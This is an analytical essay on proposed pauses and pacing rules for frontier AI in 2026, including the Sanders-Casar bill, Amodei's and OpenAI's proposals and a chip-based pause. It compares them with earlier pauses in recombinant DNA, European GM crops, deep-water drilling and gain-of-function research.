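The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Most outside estimates put GPT-4, the model named in the 2023 open letter, above that level, so every leading developer would have to stop. They could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued rules, but would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

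Many people could prolong this pause without voting for it. The department would be part of the cabinet, so the president would have to nominate its head and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. Congress would have to fund the department, and its officials would have to write the rules, which opponents could challenge in court. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, gives no deadline for any of these steps and no expiry date for the pause, so the pause would continue if the people responsible did nothing.

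Much would therefore depend on who held office. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by quickly staffing the department with people willing to write lenient rules, while a president or Senate majority that liked it could prolong it, with no rules written, by leaving the top post empty. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would presumably take the first course if Congress passed the bill over his veto.

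The permanent ban further complicates the end of the pause. On 3 September, the sponsors defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill later that month, their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. Frontier models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the first definition might have banned systems that companies were selling at the time.

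The narrower definition would allow more systems, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how many make "most". Lifting the pause would only legalise systems that are above 10²⁵ operations and not yet superintelligent. If new frontier models were close to the upper limit, the department might be able to approve little. Frontier development would then remain stopped even after the pause had legally ended, much as in Barnett's third route to an indefinite pause. The penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies would encourage companies to stay well below the limit.

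Casar also says the bill targets recursive self-improvement. In their press release, the sponsors speak of halting AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". But AI already does much of the programming at AI companies, so the department would have to decide how much human involvement was enough.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei would let AI help with research into better AI but slow that cycle. His September essay asked companies to admit permanent outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek worldwide coordination. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted companies to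 start voluntarily because laws take time, though he thought some kinds of coordination would need government support to be legal.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved on to legislation. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI's benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his five principles would apply only to frontier companies:

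1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
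5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

The waiting period in the fourth principle ends automatically unless a qualified agency extends it, and safety research is exempt. If officials did nothing, the company could go ahead, so a restart would not require proof of safety. But unless the law limited extensions, the agency could keep granting them to avoid blame. Allowing one extension of, say, 90 days would leave time to investigate a worrying result without creating an indefinite ban.

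The fifth principle has no time limit. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he would leave an agency to set them and doesn't suggest any himself. Companies would face no restriction until the agency set a threshold, so they would benefit from delay. After that, a company whose AI exceeded the threshold might have to stop for years if nobody could show that its safeguards were good enough. Amodei objects to a pause, but his proposal would permanently give regulators the power to impose one on a particular company.

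### What a wait would cost

During the waiting period, a company could continue its research with older models. If a new model lets it work *s* times as fast as the previous one, the company loses *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress during a wait of *W* days. The table applies this formula to invented values of *s*. Its last column gives the maximum number of times a year that a model could help build its successor if training took no time.

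| Wait | Lost if the new model is 20% faster | Lost if it is twice as fast | Lost if it is ten times as fast | Most generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |

The wait slows development only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more once AI does most of the research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would become stricter as self-improvement sped up, without further action by legislators. However, depending on how "much more capable" is defined, a company might avoid the wait altogether by making each upgrade too small to trigger it, even though five upgrades of 15 per cent each roughly double a model's speed.

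Anthropic is testing a 14-day restriction on itself, during which it will not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to research improvements to the next generation. Models it has found safe for internal use can still do safety and security research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January 2027. Smaller internal research projects continue. In the meantime, the company is strengthening its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and related work.

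Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the difference fits Rodriguez's view that a single company cannot hold back for long. Anthropic also decides when its own wait ends. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident caused the training delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety or security is unsatisfactory in January. Outsiders have no agreed standard for judging that decision, and the company has had public shareholders since November. According to Diario TI, Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

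### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to limit how far AI can surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, along with other tests.

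Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A perplexity threshold is based on what a model can do rather than on the computing power used to train it, so better training methods would not make it out of date as they do a compute threshold.

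But perplexity alone is a poor basis for a law. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can check them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) takes these points from TechCrunch and adds that OpenAI does not say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

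The first threshold would test whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says monitoring gets harder as models improve, so development might stop at that threshold for a long time. Pachocki had called for common limits a week earlier, but he specified neither the first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The proposal can't restrict development until someone sets both.

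OpenAI has a reason to want its rivals to accept the same rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it cites the competitive disadvantage as an argument for common standards. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI also urged the laboratories to agree on a common pacing framework immediately, because they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

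A private agreement among AI companies might take effect sooner than a law, but the companies would be judging one another's safeguards and could relax the limits together when waiting became too expensive. They would also need some protection from competition law, since consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### Too weak, or too convenient

Critics of Amodei's plan disagree about whether it would restrain his company too little or its competitors too much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports and testing but doubts that either would constrain companies much. He expects that xAI, Meta or Anthropic could write a report that satisfied the law without making anyone safer. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its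 own. He also says the evaluators already working inside AI companies do not see everything an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets.

Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The question is useful because only one of Amodei's three objections to a pause depends on authoritarian states getting ahead. The other two would remain even if China signed and inspectors confirmed that it was complying. According to Common Dreams, Casar replied to the essay on social media that laws are better than blog posts, and again called for a ban.

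Other critics think the plan suits Anthropic too well. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep newcomers out. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a common suspicion that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale. The company had already called in June for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, and Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think that call was genuine.

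Some details of the November essay count against the suspicion of self-interest. A company that wanted one convenient set of rules would usually ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, says complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability, and wants regulators to be able to block training. But the industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October would have done nearly the opposite on state laws and on blocking dangerous models, so the company's lobbying in January will be better evidence of its motives than either document.

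Thezvi and Le Pogam could both be right about the same law. If Congress required long reports and expensive audits but gave regulators little power to stop anything, the leading companies could pay to comply more easily than a new competitor and continue their work. Exempting small firms would help only until one of them approached the frontier, when it would begin to threaten the incumbents.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes for pages about making AI behave well but never discusses the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does want regulators to follow clear procedures before blocking a model, according to Mynavi News, but Congress would have to write those procedures. For example, Congress could require regulators to explain their decision in writing within 30 days and let the company appeal to a court.

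### A pause built into the chips

The "hardwired" pause that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed in October would depend much less on officials' judgment of individual models. The United States and China would switch to making chips that can only run existing models, so nobody would have to decide whether a new system was safe enough to release, and officials could not refuse every application for fear of blame.

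The chips themselves would set the limit, and companies could use reinforcement learning to get around it. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computation goes on the attempts, which only require running the model. A company with a few hidden training chips could use legal chips for the attempts and the hidden ones for the adjustments. The designers of the new chips would have to prevent this, or inspectors would have to watch for it.

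The pause would last about ten years, though either country could leave earlier if it could not verify that the other was complying. A country that left could not immediately resume training at full speed. If its factories needed two years to change back, it would spend those two years with whatever training chips it still had. This delay would discourage a government from leaving in a temporary crisis and give the other side time to respond. It would also make a mistake slow to correct, because Congress could not restore the chips immediately.

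A ten-year limit makes the pause less likely to become permanent, but it does not ensure that governments will write good rules before the pause ends. Legislators could spend nine of those years on other matters, and Ball's objection to regulating early would be strongest.

China would first have to agree. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called Amodei's September essay an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China might object less to the hardwired plan because it would restrict both countries, whereas Amodei combines safety talks with tighter export controls on China.

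### What happens if nobody acts

The proposals have opposite defaults:

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides | What ends the restriction | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training above 10²⁵ operations | President, Congress and a new department | A working department with rules in place | The pause continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much more capable model to build its successors | A qualified agency | 60 to 90 days, plus any extension | The company can proceed |
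| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deploying models above levels not yet chosen | A qualified agency | Safety that matches the model's abilities | No restriction begins |
| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond levels not yet chosen | Not settled | Evidence of adequate safeguards | No restriction begins |
| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train models | The United States and China | About ten years, or one country leaving | Training chips stay scarce until factories change back |

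The Sanders-Casar pause is the clearest example of a pause that could continue because nobody acted. Invented numbers can illustrate how much difference a sunset clause might make. Suppose a new regulator has a 25 per cent chance each year of becoming ready. A pause that lasts until the regulator is ready has about a 24 per cent chance of lasting more than five years (0.75⁵). If a sunset clause instead ends the pause each year unless it is renewed, and the chance of renewal is 40 per cent each time, the pause has about a 1 per cent chance of being renewed five times in a row (0.4⁵).

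The sunset clause creates the opposite danger, that the pause lapses before any rules exist. In the first year, there is a 75 per cent chance that the regulator is not ready. If it is not, there is a 60 per cent chance that Congress does not renew the pause, so the chance that the pause ends that year with nothing to replace it is 45 per cent. Including later years raises this to 64 per cent. The table compares four possible end conditions on the same assumptions.

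| End condition | Chance the pause outlasts five years | Chance it ends before the regulator is ready |
|---|---|---|
| When the regulator is ready | 24% | 0% |
| Yearly renewal | 1% | 64% |
| After three years | 0% | 42% |
| When the regulator is ready, or after five years if that comes first | 0% | 24% |

People who mainly fear a permanent ban will prefer a fixed date, while those who mainly fear an AI catastrophe will prefer to wait for the regulator. The combined condition in the last row is a reasonable compromise because it rules out an endless pause and is the least likely to lapse early of the designs with a fixed limit.

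The end condition would also affect how quickly the regulator became ready. Companies that can't resume until the department is working have a reason to help staff it. If the pause expires on a known date, they might do better by challenging the department's rules in court and waiting. Suppose this reduced the regulator's chance of becoming ready from 25 to 15 per cent a year. The chance of reaching the five-year limit before the rules were ready would then rise from 24 to 44 per cent. A president could also leave the department unstaffed. If that prevented any progress for the first two years, and the chance was 25 per cent a year after that, a pause that waited for the regulator would have a 42 per cent chance of lasting more than five years.

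Congress could set deadlines for officials as well. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Such a deadline is useful only if missing it has consequences for officials. Companies that deployed an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

One solution is to write temporary rules into the pause law. If the department had issued no rules of its own after five years, companies could resume development as long as they accepted outside testing, reported incidents and met a minimum security standard. The pause would end on time without leaving AI unregulated. But legislators would have to write these rules at the start, when they knew least about the systems the rules would govern, and companies that liked the rules would try to stop the department from replacing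 them.

### Restrictions that adjust themselves

Legislators could also avoid choosing a single end date by tying the restrictions to measurements. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows this idea from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. His system covers models that companies use internally, which a ban on release would miss. It estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved as

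*C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. The last two run from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. A model with *C* = 10²⁶, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.25 would score 2 × 10²⁵. If the company connected it to twice as many systems, the score would double, and the company would have to isolate the model more strictly, limit its tools or pay for more audits.

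Mehta would also count the hours experts had spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour by an independent expert with full access to the model would count five times as much as an hour using only its ordinary interface. A company therefore could not satisfy the regulator by hiring many testers and giving them little access.

Safeguards would tighten when capabilities across the industry rose quickly and relax when progress slowed. The original law would provide for this loosening, which directly addresses the regulatory ratchet. But officials would keep some discretion, and those worried about blame might use it to keep the stricter safeguards. The scale is also flawed because it compares each model with the most autonomous one in the industry, so a model's autonomy score would not rise if every company's models became more autonomous at the same rate.

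Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary trial because the American agencies he has in mind have no power to compel reports. He also warns that even a mature system remains subject to political cycles, and he finds some evidence in banking regulation that strict rules can loosen. In 2023, American regulators tightened their process for designating financial companies as systemically important, and in 2026 they proposed partly reversing the change.

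## What rules earlier pauses in other fields left behind

The banks in Mehta's example kept operating while their rules tightened and loosened, but scientists and governments have temporarily stopped other activities. What happened afterwards bears on two disputed questions about an AI pause, whether temporary stops end and whether the rules that follow are any good. Four of the best-known cases are genetic engineering in the 1970s, genetically modified crops in Europe, deep-water drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pauses on genetic engineering and drilling ended cleanly. European farmers got almost no new genetically modified crops after their pause ended, and the virus experiments have been paused twice.

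### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Several committee members did this kind of work, so the request applied to them too. No government ordered the pause, and nobody is known to have broken it.

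The letter set no date for resuming. Scientists were to wait until they had assessed the hazards better or found a way to stop the new molecules spreading. But the committee also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, which served as a rough deadline. About 140 people met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and ended the general pause after about seven months. They replaced it with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier. For many experiments, researchers would also have to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer a few of the most dangerous experiments.

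The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and prohibited a short list of experiments. They were mandatory only for institutions that took federal money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and the guidelines did not reassure its neighbours. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a three-month halt to research at the two highest levels. It appointed a board of residents to study the question, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board needed more time, so the council extended the halt by three months. In January 1977, the board recommended allowing P3 research with some extra precautions, and the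 council made this city law in February.

The Cambridge halt lasted more than twice as long as planned, the kind of extension Matthew Barnett fears. But the council lifted it as soon as the board reported. The law evidently didn't drive the industry away, because Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Congress came close to making the rules much harder to change. In 1977, members introduced more than a dozen bills, several of which would have bound private companies as well. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and new experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become dangerous. None of the bills passed, so NIH remained free to amend its own guidelines. It began loosening them in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most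 experiments or left them to committees at each institution.

This is good evidence against a strong form of the regulatory ratchet, since officials loosened the rules within a few years of writing them. It is weaker evidence that pausing helps people write good rules. Most of the reassuring results came after the pause, from researchers working under the guidelines. They had learned fairly little about the hazards during the seven-month pause, although it gave them time to agree on precautions. The guidelines also dealt mainly with accidents, because the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

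With hindsight, NIH's first guidelines were probably too strict. The feared epidemic never came, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. Nobody can rule out that the precautions prevented an accident, but NIH presumably would not have dropped so many of them if it had thought they did.

The guidelines, which came out of a seven-month pause, are still in force after about 50 years, though they have been mild for most of that time. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research". According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new requirements, the policy would extend to natural disease agents and toxins, whereas the guidelines cover only engineered genetic material. Institutions would still have to report any incident in the two most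 secure kinds of laboratory, but they would no longer file annual updates about their safety committees.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's pause on genetically modified (GM) crops lasted much longer. Under a 1990 European law, companies needed approval to sell or grow GM crops. The approvals stopped in October 1998, after the mad cow disease scandal had badly damaged public trust in food regulators. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The EU never passed a moratorium, and it later denied that one had existed.

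The EU met the five countries' condition. A 2001 directive limited approvals to ten years at a time and required companies to monitor their crops after release. Two 2003 regulations required labels on food if more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient was genetically modified, and made companies record where GM products came from and where they went. In May 2004, the European Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn, ending a stoppage of about five and a half years.

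The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals, and that bans in six European countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether Europe's approval system was lawful in general. The stoppage was already over, so the ruling could do little to bring new crops to European farmers.

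Since 2004, the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but only one for cultivation. That was a potato bred for industrial starch, which the chemical company BASF began selling in 2010 and withdrew from Europe two years later. A court then annulled the approval. The only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially is a maize approved in 1998, and they grow it mostly in Spain. A company applied to grow another maize in 2001. The EU's food safety authority judged it safe, and a court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application, but the company never got approval. In 2015, national governments gained the power to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them used it.

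Governments had made labels a condition for ending the pause, but many of their voters did not want the crops at all. Ministers kept voting against cultivation after the labels were introduced. Labels had not addressed the main objection, so meeting the condition changed little for farmers. An AI pause could have the same result if legislators promised to lift it once safety rules were in place, but most of their voters objected to AI because of its effect on jobs.

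Public hostility probably caused both Europe's halt in approving GM crops and its strict rules, and European governments might have written much the same laws if approvals had continued. American regulators never stopped approving GM crops, and most of the maize and soybeans grown in the United States are now genetically modified, but American consumers were also less hostile to begin with.

The EU has since loosened the law for one group of plants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, developed in 2012, can make small changes to a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species, and many of those changes could also arise naturally. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 directive still covered such plants, because the directive depended largely on how breeders had altered a plant. The European Parliament did not adopt a separate law until 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201, according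 to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

The new law classifies plants by their final characteristics. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides do not qualify. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old rules, and national governments can still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

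The EU's law on gene-edited plants came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost 30 years after the pause in GM crop approvals began (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026). The law does not ease the rules for older kinds of GM crop. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the EU still has no route to approval for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

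Europe's experience somewhat supports Rinehart's complaint about early definitions. Legislators had more than five years to work on their rules, but a new technique made their definition outdated about a decade later, and they took another 14 years to correct it. Compute thresholds become outdated in much the same way.

The new law has also revived the argument about large firms. Parliament rejected amendments that would have restricted patents on seeds, and organic farming groups told Food Ingredients First that companies could use patents to control Europe's genetic resources. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists safeguards to keep seeds affordable. Large firms may gain here because a strict law was loosened, whereas theories of regulatory capture more often predict that they will gain from the strict law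 itself.

### Deep-water drilling in 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil leaked from BP's well for nearly three months. At the end of May, Ken Salazar, the US interior secretary, suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells.

Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension. He thought the government had not explained why a failure on one rig made all the others dangerous. The Interior Department's report recommending the suspension had also given the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the idea, and several of them publicly objected that they had not.

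Salazar issued a new suspension on 12 July with a longer justification. It covered rigs based on their type of safety equipment rather than the depth of the water, and was due to expire on 30 November. By the end of September, his department had announced two sets of safety rules, and he lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early.

One set of rules required independent experts to confirm that a rig's blowout preventer, the stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe. It also required engineers to certify the well's design. The other set required companies to run formal safety management programmes. It adopted a standard that the oil industry's trade association had written for voluntary use. The regulator had already proposed a shorter version of these rules in June 2009, ten months before the explosion. The suspension may have made officials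 work faster, but part of the work was well under way before it began.

Drilling did not resume as soon as the suspension ended. Companies now had to show that they could contain a blowout on the sea floor, and some of the equipment they needed was still being developed. In February 2011, Feldman ordered the department to decide on several overdue applications within 30 days. On 28 February, the regulator issued the first new permit for the kind of well it had suspended. Companies waiting to start a well had by then been stopped for about nine months, roughly twice as long as the official suspension.

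These delays look like a small version of Matthew Barnett's third route to an indefinite pause, in which an activity stays legal but nobody can get permission for it. But the delays ended once companies had the containment equipment. By 2019, oil production in the Gulf was higher than before the spill.

The Obama administration added stricter requirements for controlling wells in 2016, the first Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some in 2023. Officials made all these changes without a new act of Congress.

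Europe, by comparison, wrote new offshore safety rules without a general pause. The European Commission suggested that governments suspend difficult new drilling, but Parliament voted against a moratorium. The EU adopted a directive on offshore safety in June 2013, three years after the spill, while the American department had issued its main rules in about five months. Lawmaking by 27 countries is slow anyway, so the pause explains only part of the difference, if any. Still, the industry pressed American officials every week to finish, and supporters of a regulatory pause on AI hope to create the same incentive.

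Officials moved so quickly that they wrote the main rules before the presidential commission investigating the spill reported its findings in January 2011. Congress never passed the broad offshore safety law that the commission wanted.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011, news emerged that two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters of this research think it helps scientists spot dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear an altered virus will escape. Their case grew stronger in 2014, when government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building.

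In October 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The halt had no deadline and would last until the government adopted a policy on such research. A consultancy studied the risks and benefits, and an advisory board made its recommendations in 2016. The health department published its framework in December 2017, and NIH lifted the halt the same day, after three years and two months.

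This was a regulatory pause of the kind David Manheim proposed for AI, though on a much smaller scale. The framework that followed was weak. A committee would review projects that might create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic virus, but the funding agency decided which projects to send to it. The committee reviewed only a handful in the first five years. The government did not publish the members' names, and the framework exempted work on vaccines and on tracking natural viruses. In January 2023, the health department's inspector general criticised NIH for not referring for review research it had funded through the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan.

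By then, Covid had made the subject far more political. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. They took more than 14 months, and the research stayed suspended throughout. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts the 2014 halt among moratoria that ended quickly, which was a fair description in 2023 but omits the suspension that began in 2025.

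*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that are meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or that run a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences could be serious. The outcomes include making an organism spread more easily, helping it to evade treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers "mirror organisms", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. An independent body must review projects that merely might produce such an outcome. A research institution that fails to recognise or report banned work could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

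The policy did not end the suspension, which lasts until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH gives 120 days for the guidance, but the policy gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The suspension does not lift automatically on either date, so researchers will have to keep waiting if officials are late again.

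Many scientists doubt that the new rules target the right research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other specialists in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the United States will be less prepared for an outbreak.

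The penalties give researchers a reason to be overcautious, much as unequal blame gives officials one. A scientist who treats a harmless project as dangerous loses some time on paperwork or drops the project, but one who treats a dangerous project as harmless could lose five years of funding. Careful scientists may therefore avoid the whole area, including experiments the government would have approved.

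The policy also has supporters among scientists. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and approves of reviewing doubtful cases individually, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calls the policy the first explicit ban on such research.

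Over 12 years, these rules went from a narrow review to an outright ban on funding, which fits the regulatory ratchet better than the other cases do. The 2014 pause probably didn't cause the ban, because the framework that ended the pause was lenient. The pandemic and the argument over where the virus came from contributed much more. A stronger framework in 2017 might have reduced demand for a ban.

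### What separated the clean endings from the others

The table compares the pauses, with the two halts on gain-of-function research in separate rows.

| Pause | How long it lasted | What was supposed to end it | Public opinion | Who wrote the rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazards, with a meeting planned | Little attention at first, then local alarm | Researchers and their main funder | Strict guidelines, soon loosened |
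| GM crops in the EU | About 5½ years | New laws on labelling and tracing | Hostile in many countries | EU governments and Parliament | Many imports, almost no new crops to grow |
| Deep-water drilling | 4½ months | A fixed date | Anger at BP, but strong support for drilling in Gulf states | The Interior Department, partly from industry standards | Slow permits for some months, then recovery |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | 3 years 2 months | A new federal policy | Little attention | The health department and its advisers | A narrow review, then a second halt |
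| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Still in force when the July 2026 policy came out | A new policy, later guidance and a review body as well | Divided, largely over Covid | The White House and federal agencies | A ban on funding |

How each pause was set to end explains some of the differences. Salazar's second suspension would have expired on 30 November if he had done nothing. The deadline in the 2025 order was for writing a policy, so missing it made the suspension longer. The Sanders-Casar bill is closer to the 2025 order, but it sets no deadline. However, recombinant DNA research resumed promptly without a formal expiry date, so a date is not essential when the people in charge want to start again.

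The influence of the people who wanted the paused work to resume probably mattered more. Biologists who wanted to resume their work helped write the precautions at Asilomar. In 2010, Louisiana's politicians fought for drilling to resume. Senator Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, held up President Obama's nominee for budget director for almost two months to press for it. European seed companies had no comparable support from voters, and few Americans outside universities were going to campaign for virus experiments.

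AI companies would have plenty of influence because they have more money than the oil companies' contractors did and much of the stock market depends on them. A pause in the United States therefore looks easier to end than Europe's stoppage on GM crops. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and dislike of a technology can keep it restricted long after governments have met their stated conditions for allowing it. Much would depend on whether people came to see frontier AI as a source of jobs, as Louisianans saw oil, or as something big companies were imposing on them.

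How easily the rules could change also depended on who had to agree. NIH could loosen its guidelines by itself, and successive administrations adjusted the drilling rules without Congress. The EU needed a new law, which came eight years after the 2018 court ruling. Rules that an agency can change are less likely to become permanently strict, but a new administration can also tighten them quickly, as happened with virus research. Someone who mainly fears permanent rules should therefore prefer agency rules, or statutes that expire, to a detailed act of Congress with no end date.

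Longer pauses did not produce better rules. The two pauses that lasted a few months produced rules that agencies later adjusted as they learned more. More than three years of study produced a framework for virus research that critics found too weak, and more than five years of lawmaking in Europe produced a definition that a new technique soon made outdated. Governments may take longer over subjects that are harder to regulate, but these cases still give little support to the idea that extra time alone leads to better rules.

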